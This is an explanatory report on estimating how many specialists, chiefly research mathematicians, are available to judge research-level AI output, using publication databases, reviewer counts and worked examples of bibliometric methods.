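# Counting the specialists who could judge AI work at research level

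## What is being counted and why it matters for AI oversight

Expert oversight of artificial intelligence means specialists judging what AI systems produce, in order to train a model, evaluate it, or check its work before anyone relies on it. Specialists are needed where nobody else could tell a right output from a wrong one, and AI systems now produce such work in mathematics, medicine, law, biology, chemistry and software. How much of it people can check depends on how many qualified specialists there are and how many hours they can spare. No register lists these specialists, so anyone who wants the number has to estimate it.

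### The mathematics release of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on open problems in mathematics, nearly all of them too specialized for a general reader to follow. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and offered results on special cases of another 27%. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Checking another paper, which is 62 pages long, also requires checking two other new papers from the same release that it depends on.

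All this took little computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot, or about 1,100 hours for the whole release. Checking the results takes people longer. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who sent their first thoughts to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), named three results he cared about, added that there were at least ten more, and expected "months of work" to check and digest them. The mathematician Melissa Lee pointed out in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that referees, the experts who vet a paper before a journal publishes it, can need years for a long technical one. A senior colleague of hers had opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. By October 10 OpenAI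 had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues considered a normal enough rate for research at this level.

Software can do part of the checking. OpenAI supplied complete proofs for 42% of the results in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. AI systems increasingly translate proofs into Lean themselves, a change that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in November 2026. About 215 problems still lack a complete machine check. Even when a proof passes, a person has to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, and four days after the release nobody had done so for the collection. Lee also asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to judge one of the high-profile results, and its reply was that nobody should cite the result without "a complete expert audit".

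People want more from the reading than a check that the results are correct. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects new uses to grow out of the results if and when the relevant mathematicians understand the ideas in them. A certificate from a proof checker does not supply that understanding.

### What AI developers need specialists for

Training requires many judgments. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI researchers described the method this way to Scientific American, in an interview about a general-purpose reasoning model they had tried on olympiad mathematics. They added that the tasks that matter for more general AI will be harder to judge as correct or not. A program can score outputs when there is an answer key, but otherwise a specialist has to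 score them or write the standard for scoring them. If the specialist misses an error in a persuasive answer and scores it highly, training makes that kind of error more likely.

Evaluators need only a sample to judge how good a finished model is. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, after three former medallists graded its proofs independently. Far more people could have graded those proofs than could grade answers to the ten problems of First Proof, a research-level challenge that leading specialists wrote from their own areas. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that for such problems correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

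Of the tasks that need specialists, checking finished work is the one that grows with AI output. A hospital can estimate how often a model errs by checking a sample, but that won't show whether the model erred about a particular patient. Developers want largely the same specialists for training and evaluation, so a number theorist who grades answers for a training run has less time for refereeing. Developers can add computers within months, but a new specialist takes many years to train. The present number of qualified people therefore limits how much of this work can be done, and more money can raise that limit only slowly.

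### From degree holders to available judges

A count of specialists means little unless readers know which group it covers. Five groups matter here, each a subset of the one before. A hypothetical field with 100,000 degree holders shows how quickly the numbers fall from one group to the next. All percentages below are made up.

The *credentialed pool* is everyone who holds the field's degree, licence or job title, whether or not they could judge its hardest work. This pool has 100,000 people, many of whom went into teaching or management or left the field. If 20% of them have published something in the past five years, there are 20,000 *active researchers*. The period within which someone must have published to count as active is the *activity window*, and its length is a convention. A ten-year window would raise the number of active researchers without anyone having become more expert.

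A *research-level specialist* can judge new work at the front of a field without having the answer in hand. Many people can compare a solution with an answer key, but far fewer can find the gap in an argument that nobody has read before. Publishing research doesn't guarantee this skill. If we assume that one in four active researchers has it, that leaves 5,000 specialists.

None of the 5,000 can judge everything. The *judging pool* for a piece of work is usually one subfield, so if the field divides into fifty equal subfields, each pool holds 100 people. Real pools match subfields only loosely. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, found one of his own techniques, brought over from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave over long periods), in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. A judge of either solution would have to know the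 technique as well as the subject, which may exclude most of the subfield.

Then someone has to ask them. The *participation rate* is the share of qualified people who agree to do oversight work in a given period. At 10%, ten people are available for the piece in question:

100,000 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 10

Errors in the four fractions multiply. The true answer is less than one person if every fraction is twice too high, and 160 if every fraction is half what it should be. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but four independent errors of that typical size still combine into an error of about a factor of four. Each fraction also has to describe the group just above it, and most surveys cover some other group. A participation rate from a survey of all degree holders is a poor guide to the hundred people in one judging pool, who may be busier or keener than their colleagues.

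The invented field has 500 available judges across its fifty subfields, but judges in one subfield cannot replace those in another. Xiaolei Wu read the group theory part of the October release and found almost all of that field's major open problems in it. When work arrives in such a concentrated batch, a small group of specialists has to judge all of it, while specialists in neighboring subfields have nothing to judge.

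In practice, the groups do not nest this neatly. A retired geometer may referee very well despite having published nothing for six years. In medicine, law and software, many of the people who could judge a hard case practise but do not publish, so the criterion there has to be recent practice rather than the recent papers used in mathematics.

### People, hours and years

A headcount counts people, while a *full-time equivalent* (FTE) measures working time, with one FTE equal to one full-time job. If each of the ten available people gives four hours a week, together they give forty hours, or about one FTE. So 100,000 degrees yield the equivalent of about one full-time judge for a given kind of work.

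Reviewing the 722 papers in the October release would take nearly 29,000 hours by the same conversion, assuming one forty-hour week per paper. That is more than fifteen years of full-time work for one person, and the estimate is low if some long papers take years to review. Producing the papers took 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro. Seven hundred mathematicians could in principle finish the reviews in about a week, but only if each paper went to the right reviewer.

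*Stock* is the number of specialists at one time, and *flow* is the number who enter or leave in a year. In a steady field, the stock equals the number who enter each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. For example, if 2,000 new active researchers enter each year and each stays ten years, the stock is 20,000. Degree statistics measure flow and licensing registers measure stock, so confusing the two can put an estimate off by a factor of ten.

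The distinction also matters because AI may affect the supply of people able to judge its work. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that experts expected the upheaval in mathematics to affect graduate students most. Henry Bradford, writing for Proofs and Prompts, feared that bright young people might no longer have the incentives to spend years learning the craft. If entries to the invented field halved tomorrow, it would still have 19,000 active researchers after one year and would look healthy in most statistics. After ten years it would have 10,000.

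### What stands in for the ability to judge

Every estimate is difficult mainly because no register records who can judge frontier work. Testing this ability directly would mean giving people new work with known flaws and seeing who finds them, and testing a whole field this way would use up a good part of the time its specialists have for judging AI work. Estimators therefore count something else, such as papers or licences, and hope that it tracks the ability.

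Physics Today's *One million physicists* (2015) shows how much the choice of definition can matter. It estimated the world total by defining a physicist as a member of a national physics society, because the question had come up in a discussion of the magazine's potential readership. About 0.07% of Germany's population belonged to such a society, compared with 0.01% in Japan, 0.003% in China and 0.001% in Ukraine. The high estimate applied Germany's rate to rich countries and China's to poor ones, while the low estimate used the rates for Japan and Ukraine. Scaled up from the 34 most populous countries, these gave totals of 964,000 and 372,000. Much of the difference between Germany and Japan probably reflects how likely physicists are to join a society, rather than how many physicists there are. A colleague's earlier, rougher guess was at most three million, based on a rumoured ten million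 researchers of all kinds, with 30% in the physical sciences.

Extrapolation from one well-documented country is another common method. Price (2011), in *The number of academics and graduate students in the world*, scaled up American figures to 6 million faculty members and 11 million graduate students, assuming that the United States had a quarter of the world's researchers and faculty. The estimate depends heavily on that share. At 20%, the same American data would give 7.5 million faculty. Neither calculation estimates how many people could referee a hard paper.

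The evidence for the six fields comes mostly in five kinds, each with its own errors.

| Kind of evidence | What it records | Whom it wrongly includes | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication records | Names on papers within an activity window | Students with one paper who have since left; co-authors who did a narrow technical task | Industrial researchers who do not publish; authors in journals outside the database |
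| Doctorate records | Degrees that universities award in a year | Graduates who never did research again | Specialists who trained by another route; graduates in countries that report no figures |
| Licensing registers | People with permission to practise | Retired and non-practising holders; people with licences in two places | Researchers who need no licence |
| Workforce and market surveys | Job titles, from workers or employers | Beginners with the same title as experts | People who do the work under another title |
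| Recruitment by AI companies | People who sign up for or do paid oversight work | People who register and never work; people on several companies' lists | Qualified people who declined or whom nobody asked |

Degrees and licences tend to overstate the number of judges, since a doctorate stays on record even after its holder has forgotten the subject. Counts based on publication records can be too high if the database splits one researcher into two, or too low if it merges two researchers with the same name, so they depend heavily on *author disambiguation*, which means deciding which records belong to the same person. Some estimates use a field's *top tier*, the small share of researchers with the most sustained or most cited output, as a proxy for its research-level specialists. This probably leaves out many good judges, because a careful referee need not be a prolific author.

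Recruitment figures come closest to measuring availability, because they cover people who have shown some willingness to do the work. But it matters whether a figure counts registered experts or active contractors. A *registered expert* has signed up with a data vendor, a company that hires specialists to write and grade material for AI developers. An *active contractor* is someone the vendor pays for work in a given week, and only active contractors contribute hours.

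## How active researchers are counted from publication records

To count active researchers from publication records, an analyst takes the author names in a bibliographic database, works out which belong to the same person, and keeps the people with enough recent papers in the relevant field. Each step involves a choice, so one careful analyst's total can easily be several times another's.

Knödlseder (2026) applied the whole procedure to astronomy in *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community*, using 716,990 publications to arrive at 59,940 authors in 2025 and a community of roughly 100,000. Astronomy is outside the six fields, but the steps would be the same in mathematics or chemistry.

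### Choosing a database

Editors choose which journals to include in Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Web of Science, owned by the data company Clarivate. OpenAlex is free, and software assembles it from public records with much less selection.

A narrow database misses researchers, while a broad one adds people who may not belong in the count. Brito Cruz (2025), in *How a Changing Geography of Research*, counted authors for Elsevier from the 25,000 journals in Scopus, and notes that Scopus covers English-language work better than work in local languages. Older counts of astronomers from the index Astronomy and Astrophysics Abstracts are clearly higher than Knödlseder's for the same years, because the index also included papers from neighbouring fields and amateurs' reports of solar eclipses.

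Databases also expand their coverage, which can look like growth in the number of researchers. *A large-scale temporal analysis of scientific production across disciplines and countries* (Finocchi, Ribichini and Schaerf, 2025) compared Scopus records for 1991–1995 and 2016–2020. The number of authors grew by a factor of 2.84, but the number of journals and other sources grew by a factor of 2.33, so some of the new authors had probably already been publishing in sources Scopus did not yet cover.

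### Telling authors apart

Papers often give only a surname and initials, and the same person may sign in several ways, so counting names can greatly overstate the number of people. Knödlseder's astronomy data held 2,646,097 name entries before the main round of matching, which compared initials with full names and checked the authors' institutions. Matching reduced these to 312,007, and a search for misspellings brought the final figure to 297,972 authors since 1800, about a ninth of the number of entries before matching.

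Most estimators rely on the identifiers that a database assigns to researchers. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, checked the identifiers in OpenAlex and a rival database, Dimensions, against 30 research institutions' records of their own staff's publications. OpenAlex had more than one identifier for 35.1% of the researchers Porter could match, and Dimensions for 19.6%. Counting identifiers would therefore overstate the number of these researchers by at least these percentages. Researchers' records also continue to split as new papers are added. When Dimensions added a paper to a researcher's well-established profile, OpenAlex had it under the same researcher only 79% of the time, and most of the remaining papers were under identifiers less than a year old. The overcount may thus be worst in the most recent years, which are the ones an activity window selects.

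Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions. The institutions' record systems can also draw on Dimensions, while their documentation does not list OpenAlex as a source. These connections to Dimensions are reasons for caution about the ranking of the two databases. There is little doubt, however, that OpenAlex splits single authors into several profiles. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, notes that the OpenAlex homepage suggests the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin as a sample search, and that her papers appear under three separate profiles.

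Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found less splitting. They took 900 authors each from China, the United States and Europe, and used language-model agents to establish who had written what. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese authors and 54 of the Americans had several identifiers. In Web of Science, 147 and 104 did. The sample covered only five years of papers in leading journals, and an author with fewer papers has fewer chances of being split between identifiers.

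Merging, which lowers the count, mostly affects common names, especially Chinese ones, because names written with different characters often look identical in the Latin alphabet. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites one OpenAlex profile, "Xiaohong Chen", with 19,030 publications. Porter found 137,947 OpenAlex identifiers whose papers spanned more than 40 institutions each, too many for one career, compared with 4,166 in Dimensions. But in Web of Science, Zhao and Chen found 171 identifiers shared by several people in their European sample, 40 in the Chinese one and five in the American one. They do not explain the European figure.

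Finocchi and colleagues argue that such errors matter little in a population of 15.8 million authors. That may be true for averages, but every split profile adds one to a headcount, and a larger sample does not cancel these additions. Porter points out that merging is concentrated among common names, and therefore in particular countries, so aggregation does not remove it. Even if splits and merges happen to balance in the world total, China's share can still be wrong.

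### The activity window and the minimum number of papers

Brito Cruz counted 7.5 million authors of research articles in 2024 and 18.9 million for 2021–2024. The four-year total is 2.5 times the one-year total, partly because some people don't publish every year and partly because people enter and leave research.

Requiring a minimum number of papers instead lowers the count, often by a larger amount. *A bibliographic view on recurrence plots and recurrence quantification analyses* (2025) covers a specialty that looks for repeating patterns in data over time, where 69% of authors had published only once. Requiring two papers in the specialty would exclude all of them, including experienced scientists who usually publish on other subjects. Knödlseder recounts that one astronomy author index listed 19,208 people for 1985, while a model of who stayed in the field put the number of permanent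 astronomers at about 9,000.

An invented field shows how the two choices interact. It has 1,000 steady researchers, who publish three papers a year. Another 2,000 occasional researchers publish one paper every second year, half of them in odd years and half in even years. Each year 1,500 students also publish a single paper and leave for good. Counting over one year, or over five years that begin and end with an odd year, gives these results:

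| | At least one paper | At least three papers |
|---|---|---|
| One-year window | 3,500 | 1,000 |
| Five-year window | 10,500 | 2,000 |

With a minimum of one paper, the longer window triples the count, mostly by adding 6,000 students who have left the field. Raising the minimum to three papers removes all of those students, but it also removes the 1,000 occasional researchers who published only in the even years and so have two papers each. The field has 4,500 people in any one year, and none of the four counts is close to that number.

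A minimum number of papers also changes how split profiles affect the count. Suppose the database splits one in five of the steady and occasional researchers into two profiles. With a minimum of one paper, the five-year count rises by 600. With a minimum of three, it stays at 2,000, but only because two errors cancel. 200 steady researchers are counted twice, and 200 occasional researchers are missed because two of their three papers are in one profile and the third is in the other. Merging profiles can also combine three students who share a name and have one paper each into a single "researcher" who meets the minimum.

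Adding up the counts from successive periods overstates the number of researchers, because anyone who published in several periods is counted in each. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) identified 144,314 Polish scientists who published between 1992 and 2021, but its counts for the five six-year periods sum to 264,283.

### Assigning a field, and the people on long author lists

Databases assign subject categories to papers, so the estimator has to work out each person's field from their papers. Finocchi and colleagues put an author in a category if it appears at least five times in the author's record and at least half as often as the author's most frequent category. Someone with twelve papers in mathematics, six in computer science and five in physics would count as a mathematician and a computer scientist. The rule counts this person in full in both fields, which raises the totals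 for individual fields. It also assigns no field to anyone with fewer than five papers, a minimum that is easy to overlook.

Authorship has become a weaker sign of expertise. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports an average of four authors per paper in 1991 and about eight in 2024. Some of the additional authors ran an instrument or prepared samples, and including them raises the count without adding anyone who could judge the paper. Astronomers who published in 2025 signed 3.4 papers each on average, which comes to only 0.3 of a paper per person if each paper is divided equally among its authors.

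*Demographic dynamics of the Japanese astronomy and astrophysics publication community during 1996-2025* (2026) shows how much a count can depend on whether it includes all authors or only first authors. The number of active authors rose 3.5-fold, from 576 to 1,998, but the share who were first author on any paper that year fell from 35% to 22%. The number of first authors therefore grew only 2.2-fold, from about 200 to 440. Counting only first authors would leave out too many researchers, however, since senior scientists often sign last and mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically.

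### Correcting for people who did not publish

A one-year count misses researchers who happened to publish nothing. Knödlseder treats an astronomer as active in every year between a first and a last paper, and then measures the fraction *f* of active astronomers with no paper in a given year. This fraction has stayed near 41% for most of the field's history. The size of the community is then

astronomers = authors / (1 − *f*)

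With *f* at 40%, the 59,940 people who published in 2025 imply about 100,000 astronomers. The result depends on how long a name can be absent from the record before its return is counted as a new person. Knödlseder allowed ten years. Allowing five gives 86,900 astronomers, and allowing fifteen gives 110,000.

Knödlseder also compared the method's results with staff lists from four institutes in Spain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, and the two agreed to within roughly 20%. Few bibliometric counts have a check like this. But the staff lists include doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so the agreement supports 100,000 as the number of people working in astronomy, a broader group than those who could judge its hardest papers. Half the people who published in 2025 had first published no more than seven years earlier.

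### World totals and why they disagree

World totals of researchers come from either Scopus author profiles or the national research and development surveys that UNESCO compiles. Elsevier's *Overview of Scopus Custom Data* gives more than 19.6 million author profiles as of February 2026. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), from the UN Statistics Division, gives UNESCO's figure as 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people in 2023, or about 12 million in a world of 8.1 billion.

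| What the figure covers | World total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Author profiles in Scopus, February 2026 | over 19.6 million | *Overview of Scopus Custom Data* |
| Authors of articles in Scopus, 2021–2024 | 18.9 million | Brito Cruz |
| Authors in Scopus, 1991–2020 | 15.8 million | Finocchi and colleagues |
| Researchers in FTE, 2023 | about 12 million | UN Statistics Division |
| Authors of articles in Scopus, 2024 | 7.5 million | Brito Cruz |

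The Scopus figures are hard to reconcile. The database goes back to 1788, so it is very unlikely to have only 19.6 million authors in total if 18.9 million of them published in the last four years. Perhaps the profile total leaves out many people with a single paper, or the four-year count includes more split profiles. Either way, the difference between the top three rows can't support much of a conclusion.

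Publication records count authors, while UNESCO counts researchers by the time they spend on research and development, in full-time equivalents (FTE). A hospital doctor who spends one day a week on research and signs one paper counts as one author but 0.2 FTE. An engineer who develops products full time for a company counts as one FTE but may never publish. UNESCO's surveys cover private and public employers and include master's and doctoral students who do research, according to Our World in Data's notes on the figures. The World Bank's *Goal 9* reports that many poorer countries do not run the surveys regularly or do not always cover business, and that statisticians fill in missing values when they compute world totals.

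In astronomy, 40% of researchers publish nothing in a given year. If the same were true in every field, 7.5 million authors would imply 12.5 million researchers. This is close to UNESCO's 12 million, but the match must be partly luck, because UNESCO's figure measures working time rather than people. Still, it seems safe to say that people doing research of any kind, including students, number on the order of ten million.

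### Where the authors work

In 1975, 10% of research article authors worked in low- and middle-income countries. By 2024, 56% did, according to Elsevier's *The changing geography of research* (2025). These countries overtook high-income countries in 2022. Their number of authors grows by 11% a year, and at that rate it doubles in under seven years. In high-income countries the number grows by 3.3% a year, which doubles it in about 21 years.

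China, which passed the United States in number of authors in 2015, accounts for much of this, but not all. Excluding China, the 28 low- and middle-income countries with the most authors have more than the European Union and the United Kingdom combined. *Investment in S&T by low- and middle-income countries* (Toledo, 2025) reports that between 1980 and 2024, authors per million people rose from 1.4 to 1,710 in China, from 10 to 1,231 in Iran and from 31 to 932 in Brazil. The analysis assigns authors to countries by the institution listed on the paper, so a Brazilian working in Boston counts as an author in the United States.

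UNESCO's surveys, which do not rely on publication records, show a similar shift. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia had 37.3% of the world's researchers in 2015 and 41.2% in 2023, slightly more than Europe and Northern America combined. So the shift is real, but its exact size is uncertain because author counts have grown fastest in China, where names are hardest to tell apart.

### Estimating without a full count

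When no good world database exists, estimators can scale up from one country, as Physics Today and Price did. Knödlseder's country figures show how badly this method can fail. Switzerland has 72 publishing astronomers per million people and China has 6.4. Applied to the whole world, the Swiss rate gives about 590,000 astronomers and the Chinese rate 52,000, against an actual count of 59,940. Scaling by economic output works better, because the number of astronomers follows a country's wealth more closely than its population. The American rate then gives about 90,000 and the Chinese rate 45,000. The figure of ten million researchers, which Physics Today had only as a rumour in 2015, was reasonable, since UNESCO's rate for that year implies about 8.4 million FTE.

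Estimators can also check a random sample of a database's identifiers by hand, as one estimate of the number of mathematicians did. Suppose a database has a million identifiers, and 100 of the 400 sampled belong to active researchers. The estimate is then 250,000, give or take about 42,000 from chance alone. A person with two identifiers is twice as likely to appear in the sample, so the estimator should count that person as half.

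Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and see how many of a second catch carry tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out the reasoning: if every member of the population is equally likely to be caught, the tagged share of the second catch should match the share of the whole population caught the first time. With *n*₁ in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *n*₁₂ in both, the population is

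*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂

*About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) applied capture-recapture to documents, using the overlap between citations in Google Scholar and in a Microsoft index of known size. The same method could estimate the number of researchers in a field from two databases. If one lists 6,000 people, the other lists 5,000, and 3,000 are in both, the estimate is 6,000 × 5,000 ÷ 3,000, or 10,000.

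The assumption of equal chances rarely holds for researchers, because prolific authors appear in every database and obscure ones in few. Suppose that in a field of 10,000, half the people have a 90% chance of appearing in each of two databases and the other half have a 10% chance. Each database will list about 5,000 people, with about 4,100 in both, and the formula will give an estimate of about 6,100. Failing to recognise the same person in both lists raises the estimate. Missing one match in ten reduces the overlap to 3,690 and raises the estimate to about 6,800, which is closer to the true number only because the second error partly offsets the first.

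## How many research mathematicians there are

Perhaps 250,000 people worldwide have written at least three papers in the mathematical sciences and published one in the past five years. About 100,000 of them work mainly in mathematics proper, as opposed to statistics, computing or physics. The first figure could be off by 50% in either direction and the second by a factor of two. Both are based on MathSciNet, which the American Mathematical Society (AMS) runs, and zbMATH Open, a free European index of the mathematical literature. Far more work goes into telling authors apart in these indexes than in general databases, so profiles that split one person's papers or merge several people's are less of a problem than in OpenAlex. It is harder to determine which of the people listed still do research.

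### A random sample of MathSciNet

MathSciNet gives every author a number. Agustín-Aquino (2026), in *Some Patterns of Research in Mathematics*, had no access to the full database, so he drew 500 numbers at random from an interval 899,000 wide and looked up each one. Of these, 343 belonged to an author. If the same share holds across the interval, it contains

899,000 × 343 / 500 ≈ 617,000 authors

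The standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move the result, is

899,000 × √(0.686 × 0.314 / 500) ≈ 18,700

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 580,000 to 653,000.

The paper itself gives a lower total, using a different method. Agustín-Aquino kept drawing numbers until he had 401 valid profiles, and found that 64.1% of these authors had first published before 2005. Jerrold Grossman, who had the full database, published a survey of it that year, and Agustín-Aquino puts the total then at 334,000 authors. Dividing 334,000 by 0.641 gives 521,000. Allowing for sampling error, the total could be anywhere from about 485,000 to 560,000, which is still below the first range.

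The most likely explanation is that the figure of 334,000 was already out of date in 2005. Grossman (2002), in *Patterns of Collaboration in Mathematical Research*, had already described the database as holding "more than a third of a million authors". By 2012 it held 625,662, according to the American Mathematical Society's *MathSciNet by the Numbers* (2012). Steady growth between those two counts would put the total at the start of 2005 near 390,000. With that starting figure, the second route gives about 610,000, which agrees with the first.

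### The authors outside the sample

The total of about 617,000 may not be a ceiling on the number of research mathematicians, because the index has far more authors than the sampled interval can hold. Poser, in *Verifying author identity in mathematics*, reports for the AMS that the index covered more than 1.3 million distinct authors in 2026. Even the "over 950,000 authors" given on an older MathSciNet search page would not fit in the interval. The total does, however, include people who have retired or died, since the index goes back to 1940 and keeps their profiles. Agustín-Aquino came across the profile of Helmut Hasse, who died in 1979.

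Agustín-Aquino chose the interval because many of the identifiers have six digits. There are at most a million six-digit identifiers, so at least 300,000 authors must have longer ones. If the interval contains 617,000 authors, about 680,000 are outside it, which is more than half the index.

The authors outside the sampled interval are probably the newest ones. The sample's total is very close to the AMS's own count for 2012, as expected if the AMS assigns numbers roughly in order and the interval ends near the highest number assigned by then. The authors' publication dates also fit. If the index held 390,000 authors in 2005, only about 30% of the 1.3 million authors can have entered it before then, yet 64% of the sample had already published.

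Agustín-Aquino checked the sample against Grossman's data by comparing Erdős numbers, which count the steps of joint authorship between a mathematician and Paul Erdős. The mean was 4.34 in the sample and 4.69 in Grossman's survey, and Agustín-Aquino considered these reasonably close. However, a sample drawn mostly from people Grossman had already counted would pass this check even if it missed everyone who entered the field later.

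About 617,000 is a fair estimate of the number of authors indexed up to about 2012. The upper limit for today has to be 1.3 million, because the lower figure excludes the people most likely to be active.

### How much they publish, and on what

Most authors in the index have written very few papers. The deciles below divide authors, ranked by number of papers, into ten equal groups. The first four values for 2005 follow from Grossman's finding that 43% of authors had a single paper.

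| Decile | 2026 sample, all authors | 2026 sample, first paper in 2000 or later | Grossman's 2005 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4th | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5th (median) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6th | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7th | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8th | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 9th | 28.8 | 18.2 | 17 |

In the sample, 32% of authors have one paper, with a confidence interval of 28% to 37%. Agustín-Aquino reads the fall from Grossman's 43% as a real change in the profession. This is doubtful because the authors missing from the sample include newcomers, who have had less time to write a second paper. Hulek and Teschke, in *How do mathematicians publish?*, analysed the whole of zbMATH Open in June 2023 and found that 44% of authors had a single publication, almost the same share as Grossman's. They found a median of two papers and a mean of 7.9, compared with three and 12.5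 in the sample. A mean of 12.5 is very unlikely to hold for all of MathSciNet, because its 4.6 million publications would then need an average of 3.5 authors each. That is about the current figure for mathematical physics, and for most of the period mathematicians usually wrote alone.

Mathematicians collaborate more than they used to. Grossman's authors had 2.9 coauthors on average, and those in the 2026 sample had 8.5. Hulek and Teschke found that the number of authors per paper has risen in every part of mathematics, to about 2.2 in number theory, algebra, topology and geometry and to more than four in optimization and computing. The number of people publishing each year has grown much faster than the number of publications, while the number of established authors has grown much more slowly. Hulek and Teschke suspect that many of the additional authors appear only a few times, as extra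 coauthors. The number of people who could judge a new proof has probably grown much less than the number of authors.

Many authors in the index also work in other disciplines. Agustín-Aquino assigned each person to the area in which they had published most. The most common areas were operations research (8.5%), statistics (6.5%) and computer science (6.0%), followed by information theory and circuits (5.2%). Biology, numerical analysis and quantum theory had 4.7% each. Combinatorics, at 3.7%, was the largest area of pure mathematics, and number theory had 1.8%. Algebraic geometry, group theory and topology are not among the areas with more than 1% of authors. The sample had 401 people, so 1% is about four people and the small shares are very rough.

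Half of the authors had published in only one area, 70% in at most two and 90% in at most five. The maximum was 18. Authors with a single paper naturally have few areas. Among the rest, the share who had kept to one area had fallen from 38% in 2005 to 35%, and the share with six or more had risen from 5% to 13%. Some of that rise may again reflect the longer careers in the sample. The 13% may also overstate how many people could referee widely, because publishing once in an area does not qualify someone to judge work in it.

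### From 1.3 million authors to active researchers

To estimate how many of the 1.3 million are active, we can count those with at least three papers in total and at least one in the past five years. The five-year window is long because mathematicians publish slowly. A statement on publication rates from the Joint Mathematics Meetings covers 40 mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships, an award for promising young researchers, in 2005–2006. In the five years before the award, 70% of them had averaged two articles a year or fewer. The same was true of half of a group of 22 Guggenheim Fellows, who were more senior. Mathematicians who publish at an ordinary pace could easily go a year or two without a paper.

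The share of authors in the index who are still active depends heavily on when they started. The index's published totals divide them into three groups by date: 334,000 added by about 2002, another 292,000 by 2012, and 674,000 since then.

The sample describes the first two groups fairly well, and its deciles put the share with three or more papers between 50% and 60%. The estimate below uses 55%. The newest group's share has to be inferred from zbMATH Open, where the median author has two papers, so at most half of all authors have three or more. If the true share for the whole index is 40% to 50%, the newest group's share must be roughly 25% to 45%.

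None of these sources measures what share of each group is still publishing, so the shares used here are assumptions. For the oldest group, 10% to 20% seems reasonable, because everyone in it began at least two decades ago and many are dead. Authors who entered the index between 2002 and 2012 and wrote at least three papers are mostly in mid-career, but many will have left research, so the assumed share is 30% to 50%. For those who entered since 2012, it is 60% to 80%.

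| Entered the index | Authors | At least three papers | Of these, still publishing | Active researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By about 2002 | 334,000 | 55% | 10–20% | 18,000–37,000 |
| About 2002 to 2012 | 292,000 | 55% | 30–50% | 48,000–80,000 |
| 2012 to 2026 | 674,000 | 25–45% | 60–80% | 101,000–243,000 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | | | 167,000–360,000 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the newest group, which the sample misses.

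Hulek and Teschke's charts offer a partial check on this range. The scale on their chart of authors publishing each year ends at 180,000, so no year up to 2023 had more than that. Another chart covers only people with more than two papers, and its scale ends at 200,000. It splits them into ten subject groups and counts people once for every group they publish in, which adds about 20% to the total, so there were at most 167,000 such people in any year. If 40% of active mathematicians publish nothing in a given year, as Knödlseder found for astronomers, 167,000 would imply about 280,000 active researchers. That makes the top of the range look too high and 250,000 a reasonable central figure. The same correction for repeat counting gives at most 117,000 people with more than nine papers in any one year, though this leaves out many good younger mathematicians.

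The 250,000 include statisticians, control engineers and physicists. They may be the right judges for AI work in their own subjects, but few of them could referee a proof in group theory. In Agustín-Aquino's sample, 59% of authors worked primarily in statistics, computing, operations research, information theory, control, the physical or life sciences, economics or history. That leaves 41% for mathematics proper, though this includes some people in small applied areas or with no area. But a physicist may have only one or two papers in a mathematical index, so requiring three papers probably removes more physicists than mathematicians. A share of 30% to 50% allows for both effects and gives 50,000 to 180,000 people, with a central figure of about 100,000.

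### Reviewers, society members and other counts

Counting the reviewers for the two indexes, MathSciNet and zbMATH Open, comes closer to counting the people who judge mathematical research. MathSciNet's reviewers are volunteers who describe a paper's main results and techniques and sometimes find flaws in it. Edward Dunne, its executive editor, told Research Information's *A service for mathematicians, by mathematicians* that reviewers should have several published papers before they start, partly so that editors know what to send them. MathSciNet had 15,128 reviewers in 2012 and 22,652 in May 2019, according to Penn Libraries, and Dunne put the number at more than 27,000 in 2026. The European Mathematical Society (2025) reports that zbMATH Open has around 8,000 active reviewers.

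Some people review for both, so the total lies between 27,000 and 35,000, or 11% to 14% of the central estimate of 250,000. This is a useful lower limit, since these people have a record of research and have agreed to read other people's papers. However, reviewing is lighter work than refereeing, because the papers have usually been through a journal's referees already. Dunne said that reading a mathematics paper properly usually takes weeks and sometimes months.

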